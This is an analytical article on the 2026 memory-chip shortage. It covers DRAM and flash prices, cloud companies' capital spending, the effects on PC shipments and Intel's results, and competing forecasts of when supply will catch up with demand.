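SK Hynix gained less than its rivals in the first half of the year because it sells the most HBM, the best-known AI memory, relative to its size. Contract prices for HBM fell in 2026, while memory for PCs and ordinary servers doubled in price. In the third quarter, SK Hynix sharply raised its prices for cloud companies, and its revenue grew by 43.4%, the most of the three.

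NAND flash also brought in $68.9 billion for the five largest listed makers in the second quarter, 77% more than in the first (Evertiq's *Top five NAND Flash brands post 77% revenue surge in Q2* (2026)), and over $86 billion in the third. Samsung's share of the third-quarter figure was $28 billion, which brought its total memory revenue for the quarter to about $101 billion, compared with about $73 billion for SK Hynix and about $54 billion for Micron.

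Revenue alone can't show whether the makers were charging more because their costs had gone up, but Micron's gross margin shows that customers were paying mainly for scarcity. The margin was 87% in its summer quarter, so the chips cost the company about 13 cents for every dollar of sales. If Micron had halved its prices and its costs had stayed the same, its gross margin would still have been 74%.

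### Why did price rises slow while module makers lost supply?

In late October, *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reported that DRAM prices were rising much more slowly, even though industry sources expected supply from the leading makers to shrink by 30–50% for the next two to three quarters. This was puzzling because such a large drop in supply should make prices rise faster.

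Because TrendForce expected total DRAM shipments to grow in the fourth quarter, the cut must apply to only some customers, most likely module makers. A month earlier, Han (2026), drawing on Gerry Chen, general manager of the module maker Team Group, reported in *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027* that long-term agreements would worsen the shortage in 2027.

A deep cut in supply to small customers frees only a little memory for large ones. Suppose memory makers ship 100 units, with 10 going to module makers and 90 to everyone else. If they cut the module makers' supply by 40%, module makers get 6 units and everyone else gets 94, an increase of about 4%. Total shipments stay the same, and the average contract price may hardly change because it depends mostly on the large customers.

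This explains how supply could shrink for some buyers, but other causes must have slowed the price rises. Long-term agreements are the best documented. According to Evertiq, TrendForce found that price ceilings in these agreements covered nearly half of the memory that customers were buying. If prices for half of all purchases did not increase, prices for the other half would have to rise by 25% to produce an average increase of 12.5%. So prices rose much more than the average for customers without such an agreement. In July, TrendForce's *Long-Term Agreements Cap Price Increases* (2026) had predicted that further rises would fall mainly on those customers and on extra orders outside the agreements.

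The ceilings protected cloud companies only partly. After signing, North American cloud companies ordered additional server modules, and those orders were the main reason contract prices rose in the third quarter.

Many other buyers had reached the limit of what they could pay. TrendForce said this about PC and phone makers in July and again in December. Phone makers had 12–14 weeks of DRAM in stock that summer, and their price talks had stalled, according to TrendForce's *Mobile DRAM Contract Price 3Q26*. The firm expected phone memory prices to rise by only 8–13% in the third quarter, less than conventional DRAM prices as a whole. In December, Edaily reported that some buyers in China were postponing purchases because DRAM had become too expensive.

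PC makers are a less clear case. TrendForce reported in the autumn that they were still buying aggressively because they expected memory to be even harder to get in 2027. They resisted higher prices but built up stocks anyway, so they were not yet confident that they would do better by waiting.

Spot prices fell in November, so demand for module makers' products had probably weakened too. If module makers had lost a third or more of their supply while their customers wanted as much as before, they would have competed for chips on the spot market and driven the price up. Module makers also have a reason to emphasize supply cuts, since the memory they already hold is worth more if customers expect a shortage. Han's range of 30–50% is best read as what these companies expected for the coming months, and it may turn out to be too high.

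### Was there any relief in 2026?

Memory prices began rising more slowly in July, about five months after Tan's interview. This was little relief to buyers already paying three times as much as at the end of 2025.

Contract prices for DRAM had not fallen by early December. Spot prices had fallen somewhat, but they were still higher than contract prices for the same chip. The type of flash used in memory cards and USB sticks became cheaper in November. Edaily attributes the fall partly to customers who had switched to other types because this one was too expensive and too hard to get. TrendForce still expected the average price of all flash to rise slightly in the fourth quarter, according to Yicai's *机构：第三季度全球前五大NAND Flash品牌商营收季增25.2%，AI需求成核心引擎* (2026).

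By the end of the year, the flash shortage seemed to be easing while the DRAM shortage continued. Chinese cloud companies cut their 2027 memory orders because they could not get enough GPUs and already had large stocks of memory. North American companies quickly took the DRAM that this freed up, which suggests that customers were still waiting for it. They also ordered more flash drives, but not enough to offset the Chinese cuts, and TrendForce expected flash contract prices to start falling in early 2027.

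## Did the shortage slow AI, PCs and phones?

AI companies kept building data centers through 2026 even though DRAM prices roughly quadrupled over the year. PC makers sold far fewer machines. Tan had said in February that if anything slowed AI down, it would be memory. So far the shortage has not stopped the AI boom, but it has made data centers more expensive and left some owners with less hardware than they wanted.

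### Spending kept rising

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together put over $210 billion into capital spending (capex), which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In January their plans for the whole year totalled at least $640 billion. By October the total had risen to $720–740 billion, and the companies were telling investors to expect more in 2027. Nvidia's sales grew even faster, doubling from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported on 17 November.

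The largest technology companies had also committed far ahead, promising nearly $2 trillion by August to secure AI hardware and memory (Shilov, 2026, *Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory*). Google's purchase commitments alone stood at $924 billion at the end of September.

Microsoft was the only one of the four to lower its spending plan in October. It cut $5 billion because of late "third party capacity deliveries", which could mean missing power, unfinished buildings or a lack of chips. Its plan had also dropped in the summer, from $190 billion to about $175 billion, but CFO Dive attributes that to an accounting change that moved some data center leases out of capital spending.

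In the June quarter, Nvidia received 26.8% of what the five largest cloud operators spent on property and equipment, down from 33.2% three quarters earlier, according to Chen (2026), in *Chart*. The five spent $181.5 billion that quarter, so Nvidia would have received about $60 billion at the earlier rate, instead of $48.7 billion. Some of the difference probably went to memory. But cloud companies also design their own accelerators and buy from Nvidia's competitors, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of memory prices.

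### How much of the money went on higher prices?

Meta was one of two companies that said memory was inflating their budgets. In April, it raised the top of its 2026 spending forecast from $135 billion to $145 billion. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that "most of that is due to higher component costs, particularly memory pricing", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Money Pit?* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Meta's shares then fell more than 6% in after-hours trading.

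Microsoft said its $190 billion spending plan included roughly $25 billion for the higher prices of memory chips and other components, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The plan was 61% larger than the previous year's spending, which was therefore about $118 billion. Higher component prices account for about a third of the $72 billion increase. Without them, Microsoft's spending would still have grown by about 40%.

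TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) gave a much more dramatic estimate in August. TrendForce expected DRAM and NAND flash to take 47% of large cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027, while total capital spending grew by 98% in 2026 and 50% in 2027. The table sets total spending in 2026 at 100 to show how much this would leave for everything else, such as processors, network equipment, buildings and power supplies.

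| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total capital spending | 100 | 150 | +50% |
| Memory | 47 | 102 | +117% |
| Everything else | 53 | 48 | −9% |

On these figures, cloud companies would spend about 50% more in 2027 but have 9% less for everything except memory. Higher prices would account for most of the extra memory spending. TrendForce expected the supply of server DRAM and HBM, measured in bits, to grow by 27% in 2027. If cloud companies' purchases grew at that rate while their memory bill rose by 117%, they would pay about 71% more per bit. TrendForce thought HBM contract prices could rise by 70–140%.

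The 9% fall is sensitive to small changes in the estimate. Spending on everything else would stay level if memory's share reached about 65% in 2027 instead of 68%. It would fall by 17% if the share were 68% but total spending grew by only 37%. The big four would need roughly that much growth to reach the trillion dollars that Fitzgerald considers likely.

TrendForce's estimates of memory's share also look high compared with other evidence. SemiAnalysis put memory at about 30% of hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026, up from about 8% in 2023 and 2024, according to Digital Today. Microsoft's number suggests an even smaller share. If the whole $25 billion was for memory, and memory prices had tripled, its memory would cost $37.5 billion in total, about 20% of the $190 billion plan. But Microsoft gave that figure in April, before further price rises.

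Google's accounts are a second check. In the third quarter, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and network equipment, and the rest went to data centers. Memory couldn't take 68% of Google's budget unless the share for servers and network equipment rose well above 65%, because that share also has to cover processors and the network equipment itself.

SemiAnalysis put memory at a little under 10% of cloud companies' spending in 2024. If the share was 10% in 2025, then with total spending up 98% in 2026, TrendForce's figure of 47% for memory's share that year would mean that spending on everything else grew by only 17%. SemiAnalysis's figure of 30% would mean growth of 54%, which fits better with the doubling of Nvidia's sales. Starting from 30% in 2026, memory's share would have to pass 53% in 2027 before spending on everything else fell.

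By November, TrendForce had become less bullish about 2027 and expected flash prices to start falling early that year, so its 68% is better read as an upper estimate. Even if that figure proved right, AI computing power could still grow, because each generation of accelerators delivers more computing per dollar. If new chips delivered 30% more, a budget 9% smaller would still buy about 18% more computing.

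### Did AI companies have to wait for memory?

Meta is the clearest case of a large AI company that could not get enough hardware because of memory. In the spring, the Wall Street Journal reported on two internal Meta memos about a "significant server supply deficit", according to Noor Trends. The memory shortage had caused the deficit, and Meta was keeping some of its data center servers in use for longer. Meta had the money and still could not buy what it wanted, so this case comes close to supporting Tan's ranking. But the old servers may have been running Facebook and Instagram, and keeping them longer could even have left more new memory for Meta's AI projects.

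Other companies avoided waiting by putting less memory in each machine, as server makers did with DDR5 and Nvidia did with the LPDDR for Vera Rubin. This lets them build more machines, but a server with less memory can handle fewer long conversations at once. Unit sales of servers and accelerators don't reflect that lost performance, so they understate how much the shortage slowed AI.

Memory was one of several bottlenecks. *AI infrastructure boom shifts from chip race to supply-chain race* (Davison, 2026) reported that the research firm GlobalData had found demand for AI was outpacing the supply of processors, memory and electrical power. For some Chinese cloud companies, GPUs were scarcer than memory.

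Intel was also short of processors. In October, Tan listed three problems that were "limiting our progress to meet this extremely high AI-driven demand", according to *Intel’s CEO Is ‘Disappointed’ It Couldn’t Meet ‘Strong’ CPU Demand* (Martin, 2026). All three concerned the production of Intel's server processors, not memory.

Memory costs could still slow AI by using up companies' money. The big four's combined free cash flow, which is the cash left from their business after capital spending, was $62 billion over the year to September, by Fitzgerald's count. That was 70% less than in the year before, and memory prices account for a good part of the drop. If memory made up 30% of the $210 billion that the four spent in the third quarter, and its price had tripled, the increase cost them about $42 billion.

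Investors had begun to object by then. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost roughly $500 billion of market value in one day in late October after it reported negative free cash flow of about $9 billion for the quarter. Other expenses also reduced its cash flow, including a European fine and the cost of building up stocks of its own AI chips. TechSpot's *Intel stock plunges nearly 30%, its worst day in 52 years* (2026) describes a fear that Nvidia's biggest customers will have to spend less in 2027, but the companies' statements in October still pointed to higher spending.

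Tan's conditional claim has not been proven wrong, but its condition has barely been met. The growth of AI construction did not slow, though it probably would have been faster with cheap memory, since each billion dollars would have bought more equipment. It is harder to say whether memory was the biggest obstacle, because processors and power were short in the same months and few companies explain which shortage delayed a particular data center.

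### PCs

PC makers had no comparable way to outbid other customers for memory. Worldwide PC shipments fell by 20.1% in the third quarter from a year earlier, to 62.7 million, according to IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026). Shipments normally rise from the second quarter to the third, but this time they fell by 9.1%.

The 20.1% fall in third-quarter shipments exaggerates the damage, because manufacturers and shops had stocked up earlier in the year to get ahead of price rises and spent the summer selling those machines. Shipments had fallen by only 3.8% in the second quarter, and IDC's growth rates imply a fall of about 12% for the two quarters together. That is close to the 11.3% decline IDC forecast for the whole of 2026.

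EconoTimes' *Global PC Shipments Fall 21% as Lenovo Keeps Its Q3 Market Lead* (2026) gives a second count of third-quarter shipments: 57 million, down 21%. The two counts probably use different definitions of a PC, but they show nearly the same percentage fall. Lenovo, the largest PC maker, did slightly worse than the market, shipping 15 million machines, 23% fewer than a year earlier.

IDC also forecast a 17% rise in average PC prices for 2026. If prices rise that much and shipments fall 11.3%, customers will spend about 4% more in total on fewer PCs. More expensive memory is likely to raise the average price both by making each model cost more and by pushing the cheapest models off the market. PC makers may not benefit from the extra spending, because much of it will go to their memory suppliers.

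Memory was one of several causes of the slump. IDC also mentions disrupted logistics and a worsening economy, which could push demand lower in 2027. But it traces the stockpiling, the supply problems and the high prices to AI data center construction. Jitesh Ubrani, who leads IDC's research on consumer devices, said shops worried about unsold stock might offer promotions, which would give buyers some short-term relief. Ubrani did not expect prices to come anywhere near the level of a year earlier.

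### Phones, consoles and network equipment

The effect on phones is harder to measure, because phone makers can offset part of a shortage by putting less memory in each phone. Gartner's forecast of a 7% fall in the memory used by phones and PCs could therefore mean fewer devices, less memory in each, or both. Phone makers had built up stocks of DRAM by the summer, so the price of memory held them back then more than a lack of chips did.

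High memory prices do the most harm at the cheap end of the market. Suppose that memory costs $15 in a phone that sells for $150, and $60 in one that sells for $1,000. If memory prices triple, the maker of the cheap phone has to find another $30, or 20% of the selling price. The maker of the expensive phone has to find $120, which is only 12%, and its customers are less likely to give up on a new phone over the difference. (These prices are invented.)

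Games consoles and graphics cards use GDDR, a fast type of conventional DRAM, so their makers compete for the same wafers as other DRAM buyers. Consoles are particularly exposed because their makers sell nearly the same machine for years and normally count on its parts becoming cheaper. They also can't easily halve the memory, because existing games need it. Graphics card makers have more freedom to concentrate on expensive models and let the cheaper ones run out.

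Makers of business equipment could pass on more of the cost. Cisco, which had hosted Tan's interview, changed its contract terms because of memory costs. Makers of switches and routers often quote a price months before they deliver, so they can lose money on a fixed quote if DRAM prices nearly double in a quarter. New terms can shift that risk to the customer.

### Intel's results in October

Intel sells processors to both the winners and the losers of the shortage, and its third-quarter results, published on 29 October, differed between the two. Revenue rose by 21% from a year earlier to $16.51 billion, according to Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026). Its data center and AI business grew by 78% to $7.3 billion, the fastest growth in 15 years, largely because of AI agents. Revenue from the group that sells PC processors fell by 5% to $8.1 billion. Analysts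 had expected $8.98 billion, according to 박's *인텔, 실적 선방에도 시간외 23% 급락…공장사고·PC 부진에 발목* (2026).

Intel's forecast was worse than its results. Tan said that customers had begun to signal a slowdown in recent weeks because of memory prices and availability. PC makers were cutting their stocks to match weaker sales, and Intel expected its own PC revenue to fall 20% from the third quarter to the fourth. Tan expected these conditions to last "until memory availability and prices begin to normalize". Zinsner, Intel's finance chief, expected the PC slowdown to "continue at least through the first half of next year" (Martin, 2026, *Intel Hits 15-Year Data Center Growth Record*).

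Intel also had supply problems unrelated to memory. Its Intel 3 manufacturing process produced too few good server chips and took too long to make them. The whole industry was short of advanced substrates, the layered boards that hold the chips inside a processor package. In October, an explosion at Intel's plant in Kiryat Gat, Israel, killed two workers and stopped production there for about two weeks.

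| Problem | Products affected | Effect on revenue | Caused by the memory shortage? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand for PCs | PC processors | Down 20%, or about $1.6 billion, in the fourth quarter | Mostly |
| Low output from the Intel 3 process | Server processors | No figure | No |
| Shortage of substrates | Server processors | No figure | No |
| Explosion in Israel | Older server processors | About $300 million in the fourth quarter and a similar amount in the next | No |

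The memory shortage therefore reduced demand for Intel's PC processors, while Intel's own production problems limited its sales to data centers. Intel forecast total fourth-quarter revenue of $15–16 billion, with a midpoint about $1 billion below the third quarter. It expected PC revenue to fall by $1.6 billion, which implied an increase of about $600 million from the rest of the company, despite the lost production in Israel.

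Intel had also been losing some PC sales since at least January because of its own shortage of processors. Wildcat Lake, a cheap PC processor, was still sold out even though shipments had risen by about 70% from the previous quarter, according to 凤凰网's *英特尔陈立武：内存空前紧缺，客户发出PC需求放缓信号* (2026). Analysts at Jefferies also expected Intel to keep losing market share through 2027, which would reduce its revenue even if memory were plentiful.

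Intel's shares fell by almost 29% on 30 October, their worst day since 1974. MarketWatch's *Why Intel's stock is sinking toward its worst day in decades* (2026) put the potential loss at $140 billion that morning. Analysts had expected fourth-quarter revenue of $17.1 billion, $1.6 billion above the midpoint of Intel's forecast. (Martin gives the analysts' average as $15.61 billion, but Reuters, which 박 cites, also has about $17.1 billion.) The explosion in Israel accounts for roughly a fifth of the $1.6 billion gap. Weak PC sales must account for much of the rest, and John Pitzer, Intel's head of investor relations, told MarketWatch that the damage from memory prices "came a little sooner and deeper than we thought".

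Intel's shares fell much too far for one disappointing quarter to explain. They had nearly quadrupled between January and late June on hopes for AI, so investors had a lot of optimism to lose. AMD is a rough comparison, because it also sells processors for PCs but doesn't run its own factories. Its shares were down more than 9% that morning. If that drop reflects the outlook for PCs and the general unease about AI shares, about two-thirds of Intel's fall came from investors' doubts about Intel itself. The comparison may understate the role of the memory shortage, though, since Intel still earned about half its revenue from PCs.

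According to TechSpot, Intel forecast that PC shipments would fall by about 12% in 2026 and by another 10% in 2027. That would leave them about 21% below their 2025 level.

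## When do forecasters now expect the shortage to end?

By early December 2026, almost every forecaster expected DRAM to stay scarce for at least the first half of 2027. They disagreed mainly about 2028. The memory makers said the shortage would last through that year or longer, while most analysts expected DRAM prices to start falling during it. The French bank BNP Paribas thought supply would catch up as early as mid-2027. NAND flash was different because its spot price was already falling fast.

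The table lists the main forecasts since June and what each forecaster had at stake.

| Date in 2026 | Forecaster | Forecast | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Tan, Intel | New capacity takes a "couple of years"; no end date | Sells PC processors, which sell worse when memory is expensive |
| 30 July | Samsung | Worse in 2027 than in 2026, lasting through 2028 | Sells memory |
| Mid-September | Sigmaintell, a Beijing consultancy | Gap narrows significantly in 2027 | Sells market research |
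| Mid-September | Tan, Intel | 2027 could be worse than 2026 | As in June |
| September | Micron | "Much tighter" in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 | Sells memory |
| October | SK Hynix | Shortage until 2030 | Sells memory |
| 22 October | Kang Kyung-soo, Counterpoint | Prices stable through 2027, down 20–30% in 2028 | Sells market research |
| 2 November | Gerry Chen, Team Group | Balance in the second half of 2028 at the earliest | Buys chips and sells modules |
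| 22 November | Jim Handy, Objective Analysis | Collapse to 2024 prices once AI spending slows; no date | Sells market research |
| By 25 November | BNP Paribas | Balance in mid-2027 | Advises investors |
| By 25 November | Goldman Sachs | Shortage through 2027; conventional DRAM down about 20% in 2028 | Advises investors |
| 27 November | TrendForce | Conventional DRAM falls from the first quarter of 2028, or one quarter earlier in a weaker case | Sells market research |

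### The sellers' forecasts

Tan discussed the memory shortage again after February but did not give a new end date. On a podcast in June, he said that "right now memory is the biggest shortage" and that adding factory capacity would take a "couple of years" (Zafar, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Spills The Beans on Elon Musk’s Problem Solving*). A couple of years from then would be mid-2028. In September, he warned that the shortage could be worse in 2027 than in 2026 (Fan, 2026, *Intel CEO warns of 2027 memory crunch and tighter CPU supply*).

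Samsung had said the same thing seven weeks earlier, so Tan may have been passing on the makers' view, as he did in February. Jaejune Kim, an executive vice president in Samsung's memory business, told investors in July that the shortage would worsen in 2027 and last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). The company repeated the 2028 date in October.

Micron's outlook became gloomier over the summer. In June, Mehrotra expected supply to improve gradually in 2028. In September, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026), he expected conditions to be "much tighter in calendar 2027 and 2028" than in 2026 and said Micron had no "line of sight" to supply and demand balancing. Both statements can be true if supply grows in 2028 but demand grows faster. In October, SK Hynix said the shortage would last until 2030, the latest end date forecast.

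Gerry Chen of Team Group, which has to buy its chips, said on 2 November that the worst period would run until the end of June 2027, and that by then "even money can't buy goods". He saw no sign that prices would fall in 2027, according to Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*. But the shortage had also helped Team Group, whose gross margin rose from 42.8% to 49.3% in one quarter, no doubt partly because it was selling modules made from chips it had bought at lower prices.

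As in February, all these companies had something to gain from talk of scarcity. By the autumn this was especially true of talk about 2028, because most of Micron's discussions with customers, Mehrotra told analysts, were now about supply for that year.

The contracts are better evidence than the forecasts because the customers are committing their own money. A cloud company that promises to pay for memory in 2028 must think there is a real chance it will be scarce. But the company need not think scarcity is likely, because leaving a data center idle for lack of memory is expensive enough to be worth insuring against.

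### Why TrendForce changed its mind

TrendForce agreed with the memory makers for most of the year. On 30 July, the day Samsung gave its forecast, TrendForce also expected supply to stay tight and prices to keep rising through 2027. It lowered its outlook on 25 November and published two scenarios for 2028 on 27 November, according to すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026).

The change came partly because Chinese cloud companies cut their orders. North American buyers made up for the cuts in DRAM but not in flash. The DRAM cuts began at the start of the fourth quarter and covered only purchases outside long-term agreements. Cuts to solid-state drive orders followed around the middle of the quarter. The Chinese companies lacked GPUs and were also earning money from AI more slowly than they had hoped, 권 reports.

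GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026) suggests how a GPU shortage can reduce demand for storage. An operator that hasn't yet secured GPUs for its next installation can also postpone buying the drives. But it can postpone buying server DRAM for the same reason, so the GPU shortage doesn't explain why only the DRAM found new buyers. More likely, North American companies were still short of DRAM but had nearly all the flash they could use.

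TrendForce also found that companies throughout the supply chain were reviewing their production and sales plans for 2027 and 2028, which had slowed DRAM purchases slightly. They had three worries:

- The results of the US midterm elections could affect how fast data centers are built.
- Nvidia might change how it helps to finance neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI computing power.
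- New US export rules limit the supply of advanced AI chips to data centers that serve Chinese companies, and fewer AI chips in Asia would mean less demand for DRAM there.

None of these had yet reduced total demand for DRAM. In 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026), TrendForce says it is still unclear how much they will matter, so it offered two scenarios.

In the central scenario, contract prices for conventional DRAM rise more slowly during 2027 and may stop rising in the second half of the year. Prices of all types of DRAM then fall from the first quarter of 2028. This depends on server shipments growing more slowly in 2028, as TrendForce forecasts, while plants keep adding supply. In the weaker scenario, the slowdown starts in 2027. Server makers cut their orders, everyone starts to use up stock, and neoclouds spend less or merge. Conventional DRAM prices then start to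 fall in the fourth quarter of 2027 and drop faster in 2028.

Prices start to fall only one quarter apart in the two scenarios. TrendForce did not publish a scenario in which demand is stronger than expected, although the makers were forecasting that. Its downgrade was also smaller than it appeared from the headlines. On 18 November, a week earlier, TrendForce was already forecasting price rises of only 0–5% in each of the last two quarters of 2027, according to EconoTimes, and a "flat" second half is the bottom of that range.

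*Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts TrendForce's forecast with those of the memory makers. The "years" in the title is accurate for SK Hynix, whose forecast of 2030 is two years later than TrendForce's. The gap with Samsung is much smaller, and Samsung and TrendForce may not disagree at all. Prices can fall in early 2028, as TrendForce expects, while memory stays scarce until the end of that year, as Samsung expects, because prices that have quadrupled can drop a long way before supply meets demand.

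### Flash first

Forecasters agree more about NAND flash. After about 18 months of increases, suppliers said in early November that flash prices could no longer rise. Han's *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (2026) reported that the Japanese flash maker Kioxia had become more cautious about the next quarter. TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026) reported the rapid fall that followed.

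TrendForce expects flash contract prices to fall by 0–5% in the first quarter of 2027, with prices of every type falling by the second quarter. Evertiq's *NAND flash prices set to fall in 2027 as Chinese cloud firms* (2026) describes a market heading for oversupply. 권 reports that flash makers plan to spend 26.7% more on equipment and buildings in 2027 and to produce 25–30% more bits. PC and phone makers are fitting smaller drives to save money.

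Yet TrendForce forecasts that flash revenue will grow by 29% in 2027. If makers sell 25–30% more bits, that growth requires an average price about the same as in 2026. But prices rose throughout 2026. On the price index used earlier, in which the last quarter of 2025 is 100, flash averaged about 272 over the year and ended it at about 343. The revenue forecast therefore implies that prices in 2027 will average about 272, roughly 20% below their level at the end of 2026.

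The flash market also shows how a newer Chinese company can speed up a fall in prices. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) shipped 14% of the world's flash in the second quarter, which made it the third-largest supplier. TrendForce says the company has recently become more flexible in price negotiations.

### The bank reports and the fall in memory shares

Shares in the memory makers rose until June and then lost momentum. *AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse* (Lee, 2026) reports that Samsung's shares fell by about 33% and SK Hynix's by about 34% in the three months to 20 November. The companies were making record profits, but investors were paying less for the same earnings because they doubted that the earnings would last.

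The steepest one-day falls came after two bank reports. On 24 November, Micron lost 11.0% in New York. The next day in Seoul, Samsung lost 9.9% and SK Hynix 11.1%, according to The Next Investment's *메모리 공급 과잉 우려, 사실인가* (2026), an article on a Korean investment site. Nvidia fell only 5.9% and the Korean market as a whole 6.2%. Investors had mostly worried about Nvidia earlier that month, but this time they sold memory shares hardest, so part of the fall was specific to memory.

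BNP Paribas moved its forecast for when DRAM and flash supply would meet demand from mid-2028 to mid-2027. It downgraded Micron's shares and cut its price target by more than half. The bank cited the risk that hyperscalers will spend less in 2028, the possibility that Nvidia's next chips will carry less HBM, falling shipments of PCs and phones, and new wafer capacity.

Some of these reasons only weakly support a date in mid-2027. A spending cut in 2028 would come too late to balance the market a year earlier, unless customers expected it and reduced their stocks. PC and phone shipments fell throughout 2026 without ending the shortage. Using less HBM per chip would also let Nvidia build more chips. New wafers are the strongest of the four, but few of the new plants will produce much before 2028.

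Goldman Sachs agreed with the makers about 2027. The bank raised its forecast for growth in DRAM demand and said DRAM supply in 2027 might be the tightest in fifteen years. But it cut its price targets for Samsung and SK Hynix because it expected supply to grow faster than demand in 2028, by about 22% compared with about 17%.

Those two growth rates would close only a small gap. If customers want 100 units in 2027 and makers can supply 95.9, demand growth of 17% and supply growth of 22% would bring both to about 117 in 2028, eliminating a shortfall of about 4%. If the 2027 shortfall is instead 6.3%, as Gartner projected for 2026, supply would reach only 114, leaving the market more than 2% short. A market that Goldman expects to be the tightest in fifteen years could easily have a gap that large. Prices might still fall, since buyers bid less fiercely when a shortage is shrinking, but Goldman's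 figures don't imply a glut.

Dell, which buys memory for its servers, said it saw no sign of falling prices for server DRAM or business flash drives. This is useful evidence about late November, but both banks were concerned with later dates. Dell also sells servers, so it would rather its customers did not wait for cheaper ones.

### Can cloud companies keep raising their spending?

Kang Kyung-soo, a research director at Counterpoint, made the clearest case that large technology companies can't keep raising their capital spending. At a conference in Seoul on 22 October, Kang said this spending had risen from less than half of their operating cash flow to more than 80%, and to 96% at Microsoft, according to 황 (2026), in *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*. Operating cash flow is the cash a company's business brings in before it invests any of it. A company that invests 80% of this cash can raise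 its spending by only 25% before using all of it, and one that invests 96% can raise it by only about 4%. To spend more than that, a company has to grow its business, borrow or sell new shares.

Kang expected growth in capital spending to slow in 2027 and perhaps fall close to zero in 2028. That would coincide with the new plants and push prices down.

The best reply is that businesses do grow, and the companies themselves were planning to spend more in 2027. Morgan Stanley had forecast $1.2 trillion of cloud capital spending worldwide for that year. These plans give little indication of spending in 2028, the year Kang and the memory makers disagree about.

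If cloud companies spend the same amount on memory in 2028 as in 2027 and its price falls by 25%, they can still buy a third more of it. Those extra purchases would absorb some of the new supply. But memory makers' revenue from these customers would stop growing, and that matters more to the makers' shareholders than the number of chips shipped.

Handy, who founded the research firm Objective Analysis, thinks spending will fall. He estimates that Google, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI put about 40% of their revenue into capital spending, which makes sense only if demand for AI grows fast enough to pay for it. "I do not think that AI demand is growing that quickly," he told Lee. He expects the companies to cut spending when they realize this, and memory prices to collapse.

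Handy gives no date, so nobody can prove his forecast wrong. He is asking whether AI companies' customers will pay enough to cover what those companies buy, and Alphabet's negative cash flow in the third quarter shows why investors were asking too. The rapid growth of Nvidia's sales and Intel's data center business seems to contradict his view of demand, but those sales measure only the AI companies' purchases.

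Neoclouds are the most likely to cut purchases first, because they depend on outside money. Kim Yong-kwan, who heads strategy for Samsung's chip division, told a Morgan Stanley conference on 18 November that they account for only about 8% of the market, so their money problems were unlikely to threaten AI's overall growth. If Kim meant the memory market, that share is larger than the DRAM shortfall Gartner projects for 2026. Neoclouds could close most of a gap that size by halving their purchases, unless larger companies bought the chips instead, as they did with the DRAM that Chinese companies gave up.

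### Would long-term agreements hold in a downturn?

The memory makers' main response is that they have already sold much of their future output. Micron had committed more than 75% of its 2027 production by September, much of it in take-or-pay contracts. SK Hynix had agreements for more than half of its capacity in 2027 and 2028. Samsung said in July that it was moving 60–70% of its capacity into binding agreements over several years.

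SK Hynix told investors in October that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029. That total includes contracts it was still negotiating, which customers could decide not to sign. Signed contracts, which make up a little over half of the total, are the safer guide.

Long-term supply agreements are spreading beyond AI. In November, EconoTimes cited a Korean newspaper report that Apple and Samsung were close to a multi-year DRAM contract starting in 2027. Such a contract can ease a phone maker's fear of running out of memory, even if the shortage continues long afterward.

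The agreements held when Chinese cloud companies reduced their plans for 2027. The companies cut only the DRAM they had intended to buy outside the agreements, possibly because the contracts required them to pay whether or not they took the chips. This was an easy test for the makers, though, because other customers wanted the chips.

In a serious downturn, the agreements would at first protect the makers' sales and concentrate the drop in demand in the rest of the market. Suppose a maker has committed 65 of every 100 units, and customers then want 10% less memory in total. The maker still sells the 65 units, so demand for the other 35 falls by almost 30%, to 25. Prices outside the agreements would fall sharply, and PC makers and module makers would buy memory cheaply while AI companies still paid the old price.

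That situation would be hard to sustain. A cloud company paying twice the market price would ask for better terms, and the memory maker would have to decide whether to enforce the contract against one of the few customers large enough to fill its next factory with orders. Many suppliers would accept a lower price in exchange for a longer commitment.

Team Group's experience in the current shortage shows that some memory contracts are flexible. Chen said the company has contracts but "can't get enough volume," so it had to pay 30–50% above the contract price on the spot market. Suppliers evidently found a way to deliver less when the market favored them. Team Group is a small customer and its contracts are probably looser than Micron's take-or-pay agreements, but large buyers will have more bargaining power than Team Group when the market favors them.

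The agreements also can't settle when the shortage ends, because they don't create memory or lasting demand for it. They mostly determine who gets the chips and who bears the loss if the forecasts were wrong. They could delay the end of the shortage slightly if customers stockpile chips they don't yet need, and then make the fall steeper when those customers use up their stocks.

### How much will the new plants and CXMT add?

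Everyone in this dispute knows roughly when the new plants will open, but they draw different conclusions. Mehrotra stresses the delay after the first wafers, saying in September that a new plant's output becomes more meaningful only "a few quarters after initial output". Willy Shih, a professor at Harvard Business School, has almost the same timetable and expects new plants to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028. But he adds that memory booms have always ended once the new supply arrived.

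Kang expected SK Hynix and Micron to add supply from 2027, and Samsung and CXMT to follow in 2028. Sigmaintell was more optimistic about 2027, when it expected extra DRAM capacity and changing demand to significantly narrow the gap between supply and demand (Chiang, 2026). It still expected the memory market to grow through 2028, with a possible decline in 2029. On that forecast, the shortage would begin to ease slowly in 2027, and any glut would come in 2029.

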